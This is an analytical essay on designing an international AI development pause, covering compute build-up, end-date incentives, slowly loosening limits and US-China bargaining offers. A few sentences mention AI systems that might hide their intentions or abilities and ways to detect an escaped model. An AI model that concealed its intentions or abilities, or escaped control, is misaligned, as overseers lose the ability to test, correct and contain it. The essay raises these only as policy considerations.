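In March 2026, ministers meeting in Cameroon failed to renew the WTO's moratorium on e-commerce duties. According to the US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 members had agreed to extend it to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension. The advocacy group Third World Network puts much of the blame on the United States for demanding a permanent ban on duties. Business Standard's *India must revisit stance on ecom moratorium at WTO after MC14* reports that members could not agree on the length of the extension or on unrelated issues, particularly agriculture.

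All of this could happen without anyone wanting the duties. Under automatic renewal, the moratorium would probably still be in force, because Brazil or Turkey would have had to object to the ban itself, not just to the terms of its extension. A sunset clause gives every party with a veto a chance to demand something unrelated, and with enough renewals, one may fail without anyone intending it.

Ministers sent a draft to Geneva that would extend the moratorium for five years, with a review after four, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Digital divide splits another WTO ministerial*. McLoone (2026) reports in *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* that the WTO's General Council ended a meeting on 6 October without deciding anything, and that the moratorium was still lapsed. The expiry has put little pressure on members to settle. Countries need time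 to set up a way to collect the duties it had barred, Ambey sees no rush to do so, and several groups of members have promised not to charge one another.

### What builds up during an AI pause

When the WTO moratorium lapsed, trade went on much as before. But AI could change a great deal in the first few months after a pause, because companies could use, all at once, everything they had accumulated during it.

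MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. Suppose this continued during a pause and the largest available cluster of chips also doubled each year. A company could then train with the equivalent of 2 × 3 = 6 times as much computing power after one year, and 6^5, or nearly 8,000 times as much, after five. If the pause ended at that point, companies could attempt the whole increase in a single training run, whereas without a pause they would have gone through it over five years and might have noticed problems along the way.

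The real jump would probably be smaller. The pause would forbid the experiments on large models that lead to many improvements, and investors would buy fewer chips if companies could use them only to run existing models. If the agreement also restricted research and chip production, so that methods improved by 30% a year and clusters grew by 20%, the increase over five years would be (1.3 × 1.2)^5, or about ninefold. This is why the MIRI draft bans some research, an unpopular measure that it describes as normally a bad idea.

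Better methods also make cheating easier as a pause goes on. At the estimated rate, a model that needed 16,000 chips at the start would need only about 66 after five years, and inspectors would find a cluster that small much harder to detect.

The prospect of a jump in AI capabilities when a moratorium ends also affects which government stalls. If American and Chinese stocks of chips grew at the same rate during the freeze, American companies would keep their large lead in computing power. Chinese officials would then have reason to fear the end of the freeze, and American officials would have less reason to compromise before it. If China's chip factories caught up during the freeze, the positions would be reversed. The prospects for a treaty would be worst if both governments expected to come out ahead after the freeze, because both would then have less reason to compromise.

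### Leaving before the last day

A known end date can also give governments a reason to leave early. Suppose that each remaining month of a five-year pause is worth 1 unit to each government, and that restarting first is worth 6 units but ends the pause for everyone. A government does better to stay until fewer than six months remain, and then to leave. Both governments can work this out, so neither expects the pause to last beyond month 54. Leaving then becomes tempting from month 48, then from month 42, and so on back to the beginning.

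Real governments probably would not follow this reasoning all the way, but the last year of a fixed pause would still be tense. Suppose instead that the pause has no end date and a 5% chance of ending in any month. However long it has lasted, each government can expect about twenty more months (1/0.05), which is worth more than the 6 units from leaving. The pause unravels only if the monthly chance rises above about 17% (1/6). A fixed date might make negotiators work harder in the last months, but each government would also have the most reason to suspect the other then.

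### Temporary measures that never end

Barnett, a critic of a pause in the 2023 debate, worried that one could last too long. He sorted past moratoria into those that soon ended, such as the voluntary one on recombinant DNA research in 1974, and those that governments later wrote into law without an end date. Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 was supposed to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no predictable end date.

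Barnett counted the 1958 test moratorium among those that became law. But it collapsed almost two years before the treaty, so it is better evidence that moratoria break down. Two of the other cases support him more, and they show that a moratorium with a short term can last for decades. After 1992 the United States went more than thirty years without a nuclear test explosion, although Congress had at first suspended testing for only nine months. The WTO's ban on duties lasted for most of 28 years through renewals of about two years each.

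These two moratoria lasted partly because the participants gave up little. The United States already had a large, well-tested nuclear arsenal, and few countries were eager to tax downloads. Companies and governments would give up far more in a frontier AI pause, so collapse seems the greater danger, at least for the first few years.

A pause could become more likely to be permanent the longer it lasts. Barnett pointed out that as chips and ideas accumulate, lifting a pause would cause a larger jump in capabilities and so be more dangerous, which strengthens the case for extending it again. He also doubted that anyone could prove a new system safe within decades if it might be hiding its intentions. A moratorium that could end only on such proof might therefore never end, even if most people had come to think the benefits were worth the remaining risk.

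### A moratorium that loosens slowly if talks fail

Suppose that government A expects to do well in a race, while government B would be happy for the freeze to continue. A treaty on offer is worth 60 to each. Whether they sign depends on what they get without it, as these invented figures show:

| If there is no treaty | Value to A | Value to B | Who refuses the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted racing resumes | 70 | 30 | A |
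| The freeze continues | 40 | 70 | B |
| The limits loosen slowly | 50 | 50 | Nobody |

Suppose two sides are negotiating an AI treaty during a moratorium, and one wants faster AI progress than the other. If the moratorium has a fixed end date, the side that wants faster progress has a reason to stall, because it can wait for the limits to expire. If there is no end date, the other side has a reason to stall, because the limits stay in place without a treaty. A moratorium that loosens slowly allows less progress than the first side wants and more than the second wants, so both would prefer a treaty.

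A clause of this kind might freeze frontier training for three years. If there was still no treaty, the limit on training would rise by 20% every six months, under inspection, up to a ceiling fixed in advance. At each step, both governments would also have to put another 5% of their most advanced chips into storage that the other side could monitor. After two years of further delay, a fifth of each country's best chips would be idle. Delay would become steadily worse for both governments, and fewer chips would be ready for a sudden surge. Finke also favours raising the limit in steps, but only once the parties have agreed on conditions, whereas this clause would raise it because they had not agreed.

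Setting the steps is hard because training methods can become more efficient. A limit on computing power that rises by 20% every six months rises by 44% a year. If methods also made training three times as efficient each year, the effective increase would be more than fourfold (1.44 × 3 = 4.32). To keep the effective increase at 44%, the inspectors would have to cut the permitted computing power by about half each year. A limit based on what models can do would avoid this calculation, but companies could try to game the tests.

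The clause also works only if leaving is unattractive. If A could withdraw on four months' notice and race, it would get the 70 it wanted and would refuse the treaty again. Withdrawal would have to reduce its payoff by more than 10 units, perhaps through trade sanctions or the loss of its stored chips, and a powerful country might not believe that others would enforce these penalties. The figures could also be wrong. If A valued slow loosening at 65, it would prefer that to the treaty. Each government would also have a reason to exaggerate how well it could live without a deal.

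A more serious objection is that the clause uses danger to create pressure. Each step would allow more capable models whether or not anyone had learned to make them safe. The parties could skip a step when a model failed a safety test, but then B would have a reason to look for failures and A would have a reason to hide them. The parties could also agree to postpone the steps, as negotiators did with deadlines in the Iranian nuclear talks. Companies with idle chips would press them to cancel the storage requirement first.

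Governments would have to write all this into the original moratorium, before they knew which of them would later want to stall. They would need working inspections from the first day, which are among the hardest parts of a treaty to negotiate. The clause would be most useful to governments that had already agreed on how to inspect each other's data centres but not on how fast development should resume.

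## Could shared gains bring an AI agreement without a hurting stalemate?

A moratorium that loosens slowly pushes both governments to settle by making delay worse for them. They might also agree to a treaty because it offers each of them something it wants, which Zartman calls a mutually enticing opportunity. If such an offer could bring the United States and China into talks on limiting AI, the race would not have to hurt them first. A pause that eased their fears would then do less harm to the chances of talks.

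### Attraction before talks and during them

*Ripeness revisited* defines an enticing opportunity as a settlement that deals with the dispute itself and that the parties think meets their needs better than the status quo. Zartman admits this definition is "soft, judgmental and conclusionary". An outsider can judge that the parties ought to want an offer, but can't be sure they do until they accept it, so the charge of circularity applies here as well.

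Zartman considers such an opportunity necessary for finishing talks, and credits the peace researcher Thomas Ohlson, among others, with pointing out that pain alone does not reconcile enemies. At first the parties have only a vague sense that a deal is possible, and negotiators have to work out terms that both sides want. They rarely manage this by splitting the difference on a single issue. If American and Chinese officials discussed only how far to limit training, every concession would be a loss to the side that made it. If they also negotiated over other issues, such as chips or tariffs, each side could get something in return.

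Attraction seems to start talks much less often. The conflict researcher Christopher Mitchell suggested that it can when a deadlock is tiring but not painful. Each side may think negotiating is an easier way to win, or see a new chance to share power. Zartman adds that the parties may want better relations with the mediator, or may decide the issue no longer justifies a quarrel. None of this fits AI well. The United States and China have no mediator whose friendship both badly want, and neither thinks AI is becoming less important.

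### Why losses weigh more than gains

Zartman explains the shortage of examples with prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, usually what they have now. Experiments suggest that a loss weighs roughly twice as much as a gain of the same size.

Suppose that a treaty would give a government new benefits worth 10 units and take away existing advantages worth 6. A government that weighed gains and losses equally would sign. If it counts losses double, though, the treaty is worth 10 − 12 = −2, and it refuses. Now suppose that the treaty would still take away the 6 units but, instead of bringing new benefits, would prevent the government from losing another 10 units that it already has. The treaty is then worth 20 − 12 = 8, and the government signs.

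Both governments are likely to see their own concessions as losses, so a treaty based on new gains would have to offer each government more than twice what it gave up. *Ripeness revisited* reports that in the civil wars it reviews, threats of loss worked better than inducements, and aid packages helped mainly when outsiders also applied pressure. Promised development aid was a partial exception, because parties that had come to expect it felt its withdrawal as a loss. A government could use this effect by supplying something useful first, then making further supplies depend on restraint.

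Prospect theory also gives a reason to expect the AI race to continue. People who face a certain loss will often gamble to avoid it. Many would rather take a 50% chance of losing $100 than lose $50 for sure. A leader who saw a treaty as a certain loss of national power might therefore prefer to keep racing, despite a high risk of losing even more. Zartman uses the same idea to explain how parties get into painful deadlocks.

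### Madrid, the Barents Sea and nuclear power

Zartman's main example of talks that began because the parties were attracted by possible gains is the Madrid conference of 1991, where Israel met Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and Palestinian representatives. Israel wanted direct talks with neighbours that had refused to recognise it. Syria was losing Soviet support and wanted better relations with the United States, which had organised the conference with the Soviet Union.

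But the parties were in some pain. Palestinians in the occupied territories had been in revolt since 1987, and the Palestine Liberation Organization had lost funding from the Gulf states after siding with Iraq. President George H. W. Bush was holding up guarantees for $10 billion in loans that Israel wanted for housing immigrants. It is also doubtful that every party was negotiating seriously. After Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Shamir, lost the 1992 election, a newspaper quoted him as saying that he would have dragged out the talks for ten years, though he later disputed this. If the quotation was accurate, Madrid is a weak counterexample to Zartman's theory, which covers only serious talks.

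Zartman also mentions boundary disputes that countries settle so that they can develop the area. A dispute in the Barents Sea is a clearer case of agreement without pain. Norway and the Soviet Union began negotiating their boundary there in 1970. Their claims overlapped across about 175,000 square kilometres, and for roughly three decades a moratorium kept both countries from developing oil and gas in the disputed area. In 2010 Norway and Russia signed a treaty that divided the area almost equally, ended the moratorium, and required them to cooperate on any deposit that crossed the new line.

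Nobody was dying in the Barents Sea dispute, and a 1978 fishing arrangement let both fleets keep working, which may be one reason a settlement took forty years. The gains were also unusually easy to divide. The two countries could split the seabed with a line on a map, and neither could use the oil in its half to seize the other half. A country with a large lead in AI, however, might be able to use that lead to seize the other side's share of the gains.

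The bargain over nuclear technology is a closer parallel to AI. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology under international supervision, and the International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return they got access to civilian technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. Stafford and Trager (2022) point out in *The IAEA Solution* that about 40 countries can develop nuclear weapons but only nine have.

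Most countries that signed the treaty were not in a painful deadlock, but they did have something to fear. The Cuban missile crisis was recent, China had tested a bomb in 1964, and many governments worried that a neighbour would be next. Alliances and pressure from the superpowers also helped persuade countries to sign. Stafford and Trager think civilian assistance was an important reason Egypt and Ukraine did without nuclear weapons, but Ukraine also received security assurances, which Russia later broke.

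Nuclear assistance also shows how sharing technology can strengthen a potential rival. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

### What the United States and China could offer each other

An offer on AI has to benefit both governments and leave each better off keeping the agreement than breaking it.

| Offer | Who gives what | What each side gains | How cheating would pay |
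|---|---|---|---|
| Chips or models in return for limits | The United States supplies them, and China limits its training | China gets better AI services, and the United States gets a slower rival | China uses the chips for forbidden training |
| Shared safety research and testing methods | Both share what they know | Fewer accidents, and tests that both accept | One side holds back its best methods and uses the other's |
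| A joint project | Both provide researchers, money and chips | A share in the results | Either side copies the work into a secret project |
| Shared economic benefits | Whichever country gets ahead pays the other | The country behind gets insurance, and the leader faces less risk of sabotage | The leader stops paying once its rival cannot catch up |
| Protection from misuse by others | Both share warnings and restrict dangerous models | Fewer attacks by criminals and terrorists | One side keeps a software flaw secret for its own spies |

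Chips are the most obvious thing for Washington to trade, because China is short of them. But the current offer isn't very attractive. The best chip China can buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier model according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, and Chinese companies have ordered few of them. Better chips would appeal more to Beijing but would also help it catch up, which is why Anthropic wants tighter controls instead.

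Selling chips also has a practical drawback, because the United States cannot take them back if China later breaks its promise to limit training. Renting Chinese companies computing power in data centres outside China would be safer, since the operators could cut off access. The November chip rule restricts such rentals. This made Chinese companies worse off, but it also gave Washington a concession it could reverse, as it could license the rentals only for as long as China kept to agreed limits. Chinese companies would then depend on American permission, which would appeal to Washington but might lead Beijing to reject the offer.

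An offer from Washington of access to American models would be worth less, because Chinese companies already learn a good deal from these models through distillation without giving anything up.

Sharing safety research takes less away from either side, and it has a precedent. In 1962 an American defence official publicly described electronic locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt them. But research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, including to an army, and a good test for dangerous abilities can help developers build those abilities. The two governments could limit this problem by sharing ways to detect an escaped model or test whether a model hides its abilities, while keeping training methods to themselves.

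Joint projects can last for decades without changing a rivalry much. Reagan and Gorbachev backed international cooperation on nuclear fusion in 1985, which led to the ITER reactor in France. The United States, China and Russia are all members, and the reactor is still unfinished. Fusion suited cooperation partly because nobody expected it to help win a war. If two rival governments ran a joint AI laboratory, either could use the results against the other, and each would suspect the other of keeping its best researchers at home.

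Some proposals for sharing economic benefits leave China out at first. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe suggested that the United States and its allies regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that join them, and deny other countries the means to build it. This could attract smaller countries, but Beijing would probably see it as an alliance against China. Promising China a share of future wealth directly would raise a different problem, because whoever won the AI race might not keep the promise.

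### Paying a rival not to race

In a preliminary paper, Stafford and Trager model a deal designed to avoid broken promises of this kind. Two states, a leader and a laggard, accumulate knowledge about AI. In each period, a state can spend 1 unit on research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. One state reaches "transformative AI" at some unknown level of knowledge. It then benefits in every later period, and the other state loses.

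Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

In one of their numerical examples, a discovery is worth 0.9 units per period, and the two states split this equally if both have it. The leader therefore loses 0.45 per period for each discovery it gives the laggard. In return, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first and avoids an expected 0.25 per period in damage from accidents the laggard would have caused. The laggard gains 0.45 per period from each discovery it receives, saves the 1 unit it would have spent on research, and avoids its own 0.25 of expected damage.

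In this example, they cooperate only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to race because it no longer takes the threat seriously.

Sharing knowledge would work better than paying the laggard. If the leader made regular payments, it would stop once the laggard had fallen too far behind to race, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. If the leader paid everything at the start, the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. The deal can also survive imperfect monitoring, because a little cheating would not let the laggard catch up, and the hiring and equipment needed for a large secret project would probably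 be noticed.

This deal works by strengthening a rival, which is what some people object to. An American official who wants the widest possible lead would not choose to keep China within reach. China would also have to accept that the United States would get transformative AI first, and Salib doubts that it would settle permanently for second place. Even a successful deal would leave the leader free to continue developing AI, so it would reduce the danger from racing but not the danger from the leader's own systems. The model also can't show whether a gap of about seven months is the right size, because its units are discoveries, not months.

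*Coercive Cooperation*, an essay in Eric Drexler's newsletter AI Prospects, describes much larger gains. It argues that advanced AI could design and build defences good enough to make both countries secure. In its illustrative payoffs, each side gets 95 if both choose security. If only one tries to dominate, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both try, each could get anything from −100 to 100.

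A side that trusted its rival could still gain 5 units by cheating, so inspections would be necessary, but they would not have to be very good. If inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability *q*, and the race that follows is worth 0 on average, then cheating is worth 100(1 − *q*). That is less than the 95 from keeping the agreement whenever *q* is above 5%.

This result depends on security being worth almost as much as victory, and nobody has built the defences that are supposed to provide that security. The essay concedes that governments do not believe such defences are feasible. It recommends pressing a reluctant rival towards them, preferably by warning it about dangers the race creates anyway rather than threatening to punish it. So even this proposal, which offers very large shared gains, relies on fear to get the rival's attention.

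### Do the understandings of 2026 fit this route?

An exchange of small gains explains the incident channel and the dialogue better than a hurting stalemate does, since neither government gives up much. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials say that safety talks offer the United States valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China presumably hopes to learn similar things about the United States, which may make both delegations more careful about what they reveal.

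Alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model also helped revive the contacts. The talks therefore seem to have begun with a mixture of fear and modest benefits, but without a deadlock. They only partly support the idea of an enticing opportunity, because Zartman's definition requires an agreement that deals with the dispute itself. The dispute is over who leads in AI, and neither measure addresses it. The military understanding doesn't address it either, and VOA reports that it was in no written statement after the talks.

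### Do easy agreements lead to hard ones?

George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the November summit, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls. He thought starting with something easy could produce results and build trust. Xi took a similar approach at the summit. Global Times reports that Xi praised the two countries' cooperation against drugs and telecommunications fraud and said they could deepen it.

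Past agreements show that this can work. In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which required no cuts in emissions. In 1987 they signed the Montreal Protocol, which did require cuts. The convention gave them a place to negotiate, but they also had new reasons to act. Scientists announced the hole in the ozone layer two months after the convention, and chemical companies were developing substitutes for the gases responsible.

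An easy agreement can also take the place of a hard one. The 1963 test ban moved nuclear tests underground, which greatly reduced the fallout that had worried the public. The United States and the Soviet Union each tested more after the ban than before it, and governments did not adopt a comprehensive ban until 1996. Malaysia and Thailand agreed in 1979 to share the gas in a disputed part of the Gulf of Thailand and put off the boundary question for fifty years. They began producing gas in 2005 and still have not agreed on a boundary there. The arrangement works well, so neither country has much reason to reopen the dispute.

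It is hard to measure how often easy agreements help bring about hard ones, because countries whose relations are improving are more likely to sign both. For the AI talks, it is more useful to ask whether an easy agreement produces something a hard one would need. A promise to keep people involved in military decisions would not help inspectors in a data centre, but the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects, according to The Straits Times, could eventually give them shared tests.

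Gilad Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, proposes that the US and Chinese governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would go further because each government would have to explain what it requires of its own companies. It would still fall well short of limiting development, since a company can train a model without releasing it.

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reports that officials were preparing it through the channel they use for trade talks. Using that channel would make it easier to exchange progress on AI for tariff cuts or chip licences, but it could also let a trade dispute, such as one over soybeans, delay an agreement on AI.

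### What a pause would do to these offers

A pause could make it easier for the United States and China to agree on how to divide the gains from AI, because neither would have won them yet. Suppose that the winner of the race would get 100 units and the loser nothing, and that there is a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If there is no disaster, the United States has a 70% chance of winning and China has a 30% chance. The United States therefore expects 56 units from racing (0.8 × 0.7 × 100) and China expects 24. A safe agreement worth 100 units would give them 20 more to share than the 80 they expect from racing, so both could do better. Once the United States had won, it would already have the 100 units and would gain nothing by sharing them, but a pause would delay that result.

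The Barents Sea moratorium worked somewhat like this. Neither country could start drilling in the disputed area and then refuse to give it up, and they needed a treaty to get the oil and gas. An AI pause would have the same effect only if neither government could easily resume training alone. The treaty would also have to let development restart under agreed conditions, because a treaty meant to prevent stronger AI permanently could not offer the benefits of stronger AI as a reward.

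A pause would also remove some of what the governments might trade. In Stafford and Trager's deal, the laggard stays out of the race because the leader keeps giving it discoveries. If the leader stopped making discoveries, it could share only those it already had, and sharing each one would narrow the gap. The governments also couldn't build the defences in *Coercive Cooperation* if those required stronger models than the pause allowed.

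Chip sales could become safer during a pause. If inspectors could check that Chinese data centres were only running existing models, Washington would have less reason to fear that the chips would help China catch up. Businesses have not yet made full use of current models, so both countries could earn more from them without training new ones. Both gains would require a pause that restricts training but still lets companies sell chips and run finished models. Chips sold to China would still be there when the pause ended, so Washington would probably prefer to rent them out.
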